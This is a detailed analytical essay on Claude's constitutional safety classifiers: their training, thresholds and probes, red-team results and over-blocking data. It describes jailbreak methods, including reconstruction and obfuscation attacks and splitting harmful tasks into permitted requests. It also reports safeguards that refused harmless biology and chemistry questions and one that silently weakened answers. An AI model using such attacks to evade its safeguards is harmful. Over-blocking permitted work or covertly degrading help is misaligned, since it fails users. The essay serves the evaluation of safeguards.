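The weight ω shifts the loss from the raw score to the highest score so far, starting at 0 and reaching 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Suppose three successive tokens of a harmless answer score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. At the third token, the loss is only 0.22 with the raw score but 2.30 with the highest score so far. The higher loss is appropriate because the second token's score would already have blocked the answer. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because training then corrects only the highest-scoring token.

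The researchers also checked whether the system stopped harmful answers early enough. They cut each answer at the point where the output classifier would have intervened and had a model look for harmful detail in the text before the cut. By this measure, the system acted too late in 1.17% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts.

### Thresholds under fixed limits

The system needs a threshold for each classifier. The researchers tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives:

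- On WildChat conversations with several turns, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points compared with unguarded Claude.
- On WildChat prompts with a single turn, it could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, it could rise by at most 5 points.

The false-positive rate is therefore partly a design choice. Suppose a poorly trained classifier scores 5% of harmless prompts above 0.9. To keep false positives to 5%, its threshold has to be 0.9, so a jailbreak that scores 0.8 gets through. If better training data lowers the scores of harmless prompts so that only 5% exceed 0.5, the threshold can drop to 0.5 and the classifier catches the jailbreak. The better data improves protection while the false-positive rate stays at 5%.

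None of the limits applied specifically to chemistry, so the system could meet all of them and still make far more mistakes with chemists than with other users.

### From 44% of traffic to 0.38 points

The paper describes three systems, which differ in several ways at once.

| | Prototype | Improved method | Chemical-weapons version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The same | Chemical weapons |
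| Starting model for the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku (smaller) | Claude 3.5 Haiku (smaller) |
| Effect on Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused | False-positive rate of about 1.74% | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

In the hardest human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. The 183 who took an active part spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count as a success. One attack seemed to succeed, but only because a fault let Claude keep writing for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

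This is less impressive because the system refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. Many attacks may have failed for the same reason that many harmless requests did. The prototype shows that very strict classifiers can resist skilled attackers, but it was too strict for a public chatbot.

The improved method is the best evidence of progress because it used the same constitution as the prototype. It cut refusals about 25-fold and let fewer harmful answers through on a sample of the attackers' prompts. However, the attackers had designed those prompts to beat the prototype, and they might have found other weaknesses if they had faced the new system.

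The further drop from 1.74% to 0.38 points is weak evidence about the method, because the last system screened for one kind of weapon instead of four and the 0.38 includes only refusals beyond those that Claude already made.

Sharma and colleagues credit the lower refusal rate to a longer permitted list, recalibrated thresholds and more kinds of augmentation. In an appendix, they also credit better training settings and more data. It isn't clear how much of a permitted list the prototype had, because they describe the list as expanded in the main text but write in the appendix that the later system explicitly included one. The prototype's designers had deliberately chosen thresholds that favoured protection over usability. Changing the thresholds alone could have removed many of the refusals, but no experiment isolated this effect.

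### What the fall from 86% to 4.4% measures

For the chemical-weapons version, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts around ten questions. Claude gave harmful answers to 86% of the prompts without the classifiers and to 4.4% with them. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. One test set of 5,681 prompts used techniques the researchers had kept out of the training data, so the classifiers also worked on techniques they hadn't been trained on.

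The 86% was measured on unusually effective attacks, because the researchers had discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without refusal training. It therefore doesn't mean that most jailbreaks worked on Claude at the time. On a sample of the human attackers' prompts, an earlier version of Claude without classifiers gave harmful answers only about 14% of the time, probably because many attackers had reworded the questions until they were no longer harmful.

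A public trial in February 2025 was a better test of how the system would cope with determined people. Over seven days, 339 participants who passed at least the first of eight questions spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Anthropic reports that nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't fix weaknesses during the trial. Still, the trial shows that a low success rate on a fixed set of prompts can be a poor guide to how well a system resists people who keep adapting.

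### Removing the permitted list

One experiment in the paper's appendix comes close to testing part of the constitution, the permitted list, by itself. The researchers retrained the classifiers without the examples generated from that list, but kept the forbidden examples and the fixed pool of harmless content. The version trained with the permitted examples was more than 40% better at catching jailbreaks, though the researchers don't say whether this is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points.

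The permitted list is meant to prevent over-blocking, but the researchers measured how much it improved protection, with thresholds calibrated on harmless queries. A classifier trained without permitted near-misses evidently gave harmless prompts higher scores, so it needed a higher threshold and missed more attacks. The experiment supports the claim that permitted examples improve the trade-off, but it doesn't show how many wrong refusals they would prevent at a given level of protection.

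Both versions had plenty of ordinary harmless prompts, so these were no substitute. The researchers also left out one part of the permitted list at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless requests on other subjects, or harmful requests on other subjects. Each omission made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no single part mattered most for both.

In early experiments, the team looked at what a classifier wrongly blocked, added those subjects to the permitted list and retrained it. They say this reduced false positives but give no figures. If this works reliably, it is a practical advantage of written lists, because developers can turn a complaint about over-blocking into a new entry and then into training examples.

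*HaloGuard 1.0* takes the use of permitted examples further. Its developer, Astroware AI, paired every forbidden subcategory with a permitted one that has the same topic and vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. For example, prompts about committing arson have counterparts about investigating fires. Permitted examples make up 65% of the training set. The smaller of the two models has only 0.8 billion parameters, but it averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven benchmarks of English prompts, higher than any other open guard model in the comparison. Its false-positive rate was 4.3%.

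Some of this lead may come from familiarity, because the developers made the synthetic prompts sound natural by modelling them on real ones, including prompts from the training portions of four of the seven benchmarks. They also reviewed 1,420 errors against their own constitution and decided that 77% of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmark's labels. Correcting for these raised F1 to 95.3%, but a developer's constitution will tend to favour the developer's classifier. The review is more convincing on false positives, because it went against the model there, attributing only 3% of them to labelling mistakes and counting the rest as real errors.

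In the same project, a gap in the permitted examples led to over-blocking. The developers of an early version translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated the permitted prompts too, but much of the problem remained. In their multilingual test, the smaller model flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indian and Nepali languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in a group of mostly European languages. Even if a permitted list covers every subject, the filter can still block most safe prompts in some languages.

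### Nineteen extra refusals

Anthropic measured the 0.38-point increase on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, so it amounts to 19 extra refusals. In its summary, Anthropic notes that the increase wasn't statistically significant, but that comparison treats the refusal rates with and without the classifiers as two uncertain numbers. If both systems handled the same conversations, and the classifiers could only add refusals, the increase can't be due to sampling chance. Only its size would be uncertain, and a 95% confidence interval for 19 in 5,000 runs from about 0.23% to 0.59%.

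That is 2,300 to 5,900 extra refusals per million conversations. Nearly all of them must have been wrong unless requests for chemical weapons are far more common than seems plausible. If a million conversations included ten such requests and the system caught them all, then at the measured rate of extra refusals, about one in 380 would be justified. A developer might accept this many wrong refusals to block requests for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but probably not to prevent rudeness.

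The classifiers also block chemistry conversations more often than the average conversation. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. That increase is nine times the one for general traffic, a gap too large to be chance. The researchers used a model to select the chemistry conversations, so a few of the blocked ones may have contained forbidden content.

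A field's share of traffic determines how much its errors affect the average:

Overall increase = sum over fields of (share of traffic × increase in that field)

If chemistry made up 5% of Claude's traffic and had the same 3.4-point increase, it would account for 0.17 points of the 0.38-point overall increase. Everyone else would see an increase of about 0.22 points, so a chemistry user would be roughly 15 times as likely to get an extra refusal. The overall increase would still be 0.38 points if the errors were spread evenly.

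The classifiers made more mistakes on harder chemistry questions. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Few users type exam questions like these, so the 26% figure doesn't estimate how often a working chemist's questions would be wrongly flagged. But it suggests that the classifiers had trouble telling advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry, and researchers are the people most likely to ask about advanced chemistry.

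Sharma and colleagues expect better models to reduce this problem, and larger classifiers did make fewer errors on both tests. But for that comparison they fixed robustness at 20%, far below the protection the finished system provided. Errors might not fall as quickly at a stricter setting.

### Prompting, model size and more data

The researchers also compared their classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a classifier. They tried a plain prompt, one that asked for written reasoning and one with 32 examples from the training set. The trained classifiers caught more jailbreaks and added fewer refusals than all three, even though they were based on the smaller Haiku model. They were also the cheapest option, adding 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. The prompted version generally improved with more examples but never matched the trained classifiers.

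The prompts didn't contain the constitution, so this test doesn't compare two ways of using one. They described the task in about a page, with a general ban on information useful for mass harm with chemicals and a warning not to be overzealous. They left out the long list of permitted subjects, which the researchers had found very important in training. The trained input classifier used the same page of instructions as the plain prompt. The result therefore shows the value of training on thousands of relevant examples, but doesn't show how well a prompted model would do if given the lists of both permitted and prohibited subjects.

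The instructions also told the model to flag every message in code, regardless of its content, and to err on the side of caution with unintelligible text. Some of the prompted models' extra refusals may therefore have been correct under their instructions.

Other experiments changed the classifier while keeping the rules the same. Across five model sizes, larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate, and larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on unfamiliar techniques. Training on more of the data helped substantially, and using more kinds of augmentation generally helped too. The improved system also had more data and more augmentation than the prototype, so it could have done better even with the same constitution.

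### The missing comparison

A fair test of the constitution would compare two versions of a moderation classifier, both trained from the same starting model with the same number of examples, the same augmentation and the same pool of harmless content. A model would generate the examples for one version from the full constitution and for the other from category names alone. The researchers would set both thresholds to the same false-positive rate and compare recall on labels that neither version had influenced. A search of research preprints found no study of this kind.

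*ConsisGuard* comes closest to testing the effect of the constitution itself. Its developers had a larger model explain the correct verdict for each training example by referring to a safety constitution. They kept the examples whose explanations applied the constitution properly and led to the verdict. Without this whole stage, the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 fell from 81.6% to 75.9% on prompts and from 81.7% to 77.9% on answers. But the stage also taught the model to reason in writing, so the drop can't all be due to the missing constitution.

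The same study also tested a smaller, more informative change, in which the developers kept the explanations but stopped checking them for correct use of the constitution. F1 fell by about 1.6 points on both prompts and answers, to 79.9% and 80.1%. Faithfulness to the written rules therefore seems to have made some difference, though the check may also have removed explanations that were poor in other ways.

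Other studies withhold the rules only when the classifier is in use. *BabelSafe* (2026) tested a trained guard model with and without the policy in its prompt. Including the policy raised F1 from 0.95 to 0.97 on simple prompts and from 0.54 to 0.66 on answers. Training had evidently taught the model most of what it needed to judge plainly harmful requests, but even with the policy, it missed about half of the harmful answers.

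The effect was much larger when Li and colleagues removed the whole policy on DynaBench, where rules can be as arbitrary as a ban on emojis. Accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points, and F1 dropped below 6% because the models called almost everything safe. Written rules matter most when a model couldn't have guessed them, and the same is probably true in training. If so, comparing classifiers trained with and without written rules would tend to show a smaller benefit on weapons or violence than on a platform's unusual rules.

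The search also found no study that applies Bai and colleagues' critique-and-revision method to a moderation classifier. The method is hard to apply to a classifier's verdict, because it improves a long answer in steps and a verdict may be a single word. A developer could use it on the training examples instead. HaloGuard's developers do something similar, using a model to check each generated prompt against the constitution and rewrite it if it no longer fits its category. They don't report how the classifier performs without this step.

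*Statutory AI* (2026) calls critique and revision a moderation method but applies it to a chatbot's answers. According to two AI judges, four rounds of the original method reduced the share of vulnerable answers by at least 42 percentage points, and a version built on legal norms reduced it by at least 52. Both methods rewrite answers without first deciding whether they break a rule, so these results don't measure precision or wrongful flags.

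*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares a chatbot with and without training based on principles. The researchers trained a small Llama model to prefer answers chosen under Anthropic's earlier principles. Its score for refusing harmless requests fell from 0.56 to 0.42 with all 58 principles and to 0.39 with a selection of 15, while its resistance to jailbreaks and misuse improved. The training used 11,230 conversations about harmful subjects that the original model was not trained on, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the principles.

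## What classifiers in use have shown

Anthropic has published several counts of how often the guardrails around its Claude models intervene on live traffic. The accuracy of these interventions is harder to establish because nobody has labelled the traffic.

### Judging an answer together with its prompt

The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025 judged the user's prompt and Claude's answer separately, and attackers learned to split harmful content between the two. Cunningham and colleagues describe two such attacks. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless-looking text, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks Claude to put them together. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets Claude to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings".

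Such disguises also make Claude less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Because the drop varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks Claude's answer alongside it, in batches, as Claude writes. The prompt can show, for example, that the food flavourings in a recipe are code for something else.

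Anthropic paid people to attack this system, an older-style one and two later designs, all of which guarded against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cost is relative to the older design.

| | Attack queries | Serious breaks | Breaks per million queries | Cost | Real traffic refused |
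|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

There were too few breaks to rank the systems. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older design, it would still have had two or fewer of their 15 combined breaks about 25% of the time. The equivalent chance for the final system is about 15%. The three newer systems together had 8 breaks in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a gap that large with the older design less than 5% of the time. The newer designs are therefore probably harder to break, though Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the target questions.

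Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the final system. They also found none for the two-stage cascade that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Bugs in the surrounding software created effective jailbreaks during development, and better rules wouldn't have prevented those.

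### Why a loose first threshold causes few refusals

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it. This first stage screens everything and sends suspicious exchanges to the second stage, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some computing time, but the user never notices it.

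The share of traffic refused is a product:

Share refused = share escalated × share of escalated exchanges that the second stage flags

In the final system, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% and let the rest through. If the first stage had blocked every exchange it escalated, it would have blocked about 110 times as many exchanges as the system flagged.

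The first threshold needs to be loose because the second stage can't recover what the first one misses:

Recall = share of harmful exchanges escalated × share of those that the second stage flags

If the first stage escalates 99% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the system catches 94%. If the first stage used a stricter threshold and escalated only 80%, the system could catch at most 80%.

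In the first version of this cascade, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. Running the first stage on all traffic used roughly 77% of the total compute, so the next saving had to come from that stage.

### Reading the guarded model's activity

The final system replaces that small language model with a linear probe. To write its answer, Claude already produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small language model.

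A single odd token can produce a high score, so in training the probe averages over 16 tokens:

zₜ = average over the last 16 tokens of (w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations at a token, and w and b are learned. A positive zₜ means that the answer is probably harmful. The training loss gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm:

Loss = sum over t of vₜ × BCE(y, pₜ), with vₜ = exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

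As in the 2025 classifiers, y is the label for the whole text and binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalises confident mistakes. The probability pₜ is 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ)).

The weights solve a problem that arises when one label covers a whole exchange. Many harmful answers begin innocently, and a harmless answer may begin with the same words, so an ordinary loss would push the probe towards 50% for that shared opening. If a harmful answer scores −4 at an innocent point and 3 at a harmful one, the innocent point counts for less than 0.1% of the weighted loss, and the probe can score it as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, which suits a system where one flag ends the answer.

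On about 7,000 exchanges from human attacks, the best probe let through about 1.4% and almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two separate language models, because the probe's mistakes were more independent of the classifier's. The researchers chose the best weighting on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the result, although equal weights did nearly as well.

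However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Its score counts for 55% of the final decision on escalated exchanges, so those decisions may show some of the same tendency. The 2025 version already blocked chemistry conversations far more often than others, and it is unclear from the overall flag rate whether this gap has narrowed.

### Where the fall to 0.05% came from

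The 0.05% figure comes from traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records its verdicts on real conversations without acting on them. The paper compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for the 2025 classifiers, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the difference as an 87% drop.

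That comparison overstates what the new design achieved. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so more than nine-tenths of the fall from 0.38% came before they added exchange classifiers, escalation or probes. The final system refuses about a third less traffic than that version but more than the two intermediate systems, so the main advantage of adding probes was that they reduced computation.

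Much of the earlier fall probably came from stricter thresholds. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues allowed false positives on up to 5% of WildChat's single prompts. Cunningham and colleagues later set the older-style system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

Even the comparison with 0.073% is rough, because the two systems guarded different Claude models, so their users and questions probably differed. The 0.38% is also a slightly different measure, because it counted only extra refusals by a system that screened for chemical weapons alone. The newer systems cover four kinds of weapon, which makes their low rates more impressive.

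Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the figure in the paper covers every query that the system flagged. Nobody labelled the traffic, so some of the 500 flags per million may have been correct. Precision would be 2% if 10 of them were correct and 80% if 400 were. Either way, the system wrongly flagged at most 500 queries per million, which is a low rate of over-blocking for most users. The flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful queries got through.

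### Claude Fable 5 and the rerouting of biology

Anthropic used much broader classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026. Fable is the generally available version of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer without restrictions. Vetted organisations could use the same model with fewer safeguards under the name Claude Mythos 5.

When Fable's classifiers flag a request, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic applied this fallback to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, and to attempts to copy Claude's abilities by training another model on its answers.

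Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, its new models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic rerouted most biology and chemistry requests and promised to narrow the safeguards later.

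In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, which is a share of queries. If a session contained 20 queries and each had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, about 1% of sessions would have at least one flag. More importantly, the average includes both people who never mention biology and people who ask only about biology.

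A small outside test found that Fable 5's safety classifier blocked questions in some subjects much more often than in others. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which is unsigned and undated, tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine, but none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

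The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how the body recovers from intense exercise. The testers took the higher block rate for school biology than for virology as evidence that the classifier can't tell teaching from research. That gap was four questions in samples of 15, which could be chance. But the classifier blocked all 15 school biology questions, so the true block rate for questions like these is very unlikely to be below 78%.

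The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged only 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions. Anthropic had since decided to reroute nearly the whole subject, so the difference doesn't mean that its classifiers had become less accurate. Under that policy, sending the giraffe question to Opus was correct.

### What counts as a false positive

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic's classifiers block harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still hasn't reached anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

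That announcement counts harmless requests inside the margin as false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes those requests. The two definitions can give very different error rates for the same system. Under the second definition, a developer could reduce its false positives by declaring a wider margin, even if users got the same fallbacks as before.

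### What the safeguards cost users

Passing a flagged request to another model is milder than refusing it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the safeguards overeager but argued that the realistic alternative to a Fable that hands 5% of requests to Opus was having Opus answer all of them. Anthropic similarly says that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The argument works for a programmer who occasionally triggers the filter, but a biology student whose every question goes to Opus gains little from the launch, even though they lose nothing they had before.

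*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that for software connected directly to Fable, a flag led to a refusal unless the developer had switched on the fallback. The article also reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. In the MMLU test, a flag produced an error message, and according to the test, one such error can halt a larger automated job.

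Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic restored the model in July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

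The company Mercor tested Fable before and after the new classifier was introduced. Fable's score on Mercor's software engineering benchmark fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%, while its results on other professional work hardly changed. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so the classifier apparently removed about half of Fable's lead on programming tasks. This is better evidence that a classifier caused a change than most deployment data, because the benchmark stayed the same and Anthropic describes changes only to the safeguards. It also shows that a fix for one jailbreak can make a model much less useful to people who have nothing to do with that jailbreak.

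Developers complained about the interruptions. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of them (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) said the new release addressed customer feedback, including feedback about safeguards.

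A separate safeguard caused more anger because users couldn't see it. On some requests about developing advanced AI models, Fable gave less effective help without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison reported a "huge outcry", after which Anthropic apologised and changed these cases to visible fallbacks. Hidden safeguards also make over-blocking harder to measure, because people can't report a wrongful block they don't know about, and complaints are one of the few ways a developer learns which harmless subjects its rules wrongly block.

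### Rewriting the biology constitution

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that a revised classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products in testing. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution (the rules from which the company develops training data) to describe permitted uses in detail. It consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier.

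Fable could now interpret lab results, explain symptoms, teach biology and help healthcare professionals with more of their clinical work. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Sharma and colleagues described correcting over-blocking in this way but gave no figures, so the Fable revision, made about two months after launch, adds evidence that the process works on a real product. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the written text, because Anthropic changed the rules, the training data and the classifier together and also narrowed the safety margin.

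Part of the 85% follows from the change of policy. Anthropic meant to reroute a question about blood test results at launch, but to allow it in August. Any classifier that applied each policy correctly would therefore have produced fewer fallbacks after the change. Measuring how much more accurate the classifier became would require scoring the old and new versions on the same requests against the August rules.

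Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement gives no rate of missed harmful requests. That rate can't be inferred from the reduction in fallbacks. Suppose the old classifier rerouted 20,000 biology requests, including all 20 dangerous ones, and the new one reroutes 3,000. Fallbacks drop by 85% whether the new classifier catches all 20 dangerous requests or misses 5, but missing 5 lowers recall from 100% to 75%.

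### Cybersecurity from September to November

Anthropic changed its cybersecurity rules with the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The new rules let anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but still block the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often don't. The company admits that this will sometimes block people who have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program.

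Like Constitutional Classifiers++, the filter uses a probe followed by a trained language model. Anthropic started with a collection of harmful exchanges as training data, then added imitations of known jailbreaks and attacks written by other AI models. The system card doesn't describe generating this data from a constitution, so the results are weaker evidence about written rules than the biology revision is.

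Anthropic did report recall for cybersecurity, where Fable 5.1's classifiers scored at or near 100% on a set of harmful examples. Because the classifiers pass this test so easily, it can't detect small weaknesses, and it contains only attacks Anthropic already knew about. In a harder test, an AI attacker had 400 calls to get help with tasks such as encrypting a victim's files, and could go back and try another approach whenever the filter blocked it. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

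Outside testing by Trajectory Labs showed a limit of judging each request by what it asks for. The testers sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours, trying to get working attacks on known vulnerabilities. They didn't get a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of these, they split the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. A classifier that applied the policy perfectly to each request would still let those requests through.

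To measure over-blocking, Anthropic took real cybersecurity conversations with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to select the purely defensive ones, such as fixing a known flaw or responding to an attack. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. This measure is much closer to a false-positive rate than a count of fallbacks is, because the conversations have reference labels and every system is tested on the same ones. However, the labels depend on how one model applied the policy, and people may ask Opus for different things than they would ask Fable.

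Axios reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also mentioned 85% fewer for biology, but that figure appears to repeat the August improvement, since the system card states that Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

The latest figures are for Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that early testing across the Claude chatbot and two of Anthropic's work tools found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these were the only two kinds, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

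If the biology figures can be combined, an 85% cut followed by a 40% cut leaves 9% of the fallbacks at launch. The figures may not be comparable, because the people using Fable have probably changed. A biologist whose questions kept falling back to Opus may have stopped asking Fable about biology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos instead. Both would lower the number of blocks even if the classifier stayed the same. Running the old and new classifiers on the same requests avoids this problem.

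### Finding what a classifier missed

Recall is even harder to measure when harmful requests are very rare. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, finding 100 of them in a random sample would take about 10 million labels. If the first stage of a two-stage system escalates 5.5% of traffic, including 99% of the harmful requests, labelling only the escalated requests would reduce this to around 560,000. But this sample leaves out every attack that got past the first stage, which are the attacks a developer most needs to know about.

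Checking past conversations also requires storing them, so users lose some privacy in exchange for better error measurement. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find false positives. The customer feedback that Anthropic acknowledged in September also concerned data retention.

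Outsiders can't repeat such checks on private conversations. Public posts are easier to check, as Majumdar and colleagues showed with a random sample from Bluesky. A social platform that moderates with a language model and a written policy could publish error rates from a similar sample, including posts the model left up. The share of decisions reversed on appeal would be a poor substitute, because it covers only removals that authors contest and misses violations that stayed online.

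Measuring the effect of a rewritten constitution would take fewer labels than measuring recall. A developer could train two classifiers in the same way, one from the old text and one from the new, run both on the same traffic without acting on their verdicts, and label only the requests on which they disagree. Where the verdicts match, both classifiers are right or both are wrong, so those requests can't change the difference in accuracy. If the two disagreed on 0.1% of a million requests, 1,000 labels would be enough to count how many errors the new text fixed and how many it introduced.

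## Audits of whose speech is wrongly blocked

A new rule can fix more errors than it causes and still make moderation worse for one group of users. An audit can detect this by comparing false-positive rates across groups.

Suppose 10,000 permitted posts include 9,500 in standard English and 500 in a dialect. A classifier wrongly flags 1% of the standard English posts (95) and 20% of the dialect posts (100). Its overall false-positive rate is 1.95%, which looks low only because dialect posts are rare. They make up 5% of the posts but get just over half of the wrong flags. If the developer halved the error rate for standard English, the overall rate would fall to about 1.5%, but the classifier would still wrongly flag 20% of dialect posts. The filters around Claude had a similar gap in false-positive rates between chemistry questions and other conversations.

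Two groups' posts may differ in subject, so auditors often use matched texts, such as the same request in two dialects. Matching helps to isolate the cause of a gap in blocking rates but doesn't show how often such texts occur on a platform.

Some gaps between groups' measured error rates are due to chance. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) simulated ten groups that all had a true error rate of 10%. The highest and lowest measured rates differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 posts per group, and 4.6 points with 400. They therefore recommend shuffling the verdicts between groups many times to see how large a gap chance alone produces. They calculate that an audit needs about 200 posts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting one group with an error rate 10 points above the rest, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference.

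An audit also has to count missed violations. A filter that can't read a language will flag almost nothing in it, so it will look fair if the audit reports only false positives.

### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against that group by using it with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how eight AI models and Perspective API handle reclaimed slurs. Perspective API, which many platforms used, is an older toxicity-scoring service that is now being retired.

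The audit used 300 texts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. About half came from Twitter. Most of the others came from DynaHate, a dataset of texts that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers, so the sample may be harder to classify than ordinary posts. At least five members of the community targeted by the slur labelled each text. They had to assume that the author belonged to that community and judge whether the slur was reclaimed. By majority vote, about 59% of the uses were reclaimed.

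Chance and Chang compared four moderation models with four related general-purpose ones: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildLlama. The table shows what each moderation model's policy covers and how the model treated reclaimed slurs.

| | Relevant policy | Reclaimed slurs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Bans content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race | Often flagged, especially the n-word and f-word |
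| ShieldGemma | Bans racial slurs but allows positive references to a group | Often flagged |
| WildGuard | Has a hate-speech category with no definition | All flagged |
| OpenAI's moderation model | Covers content that expresses or promotes hate or harassment | Often given high scores for hate or harassment |

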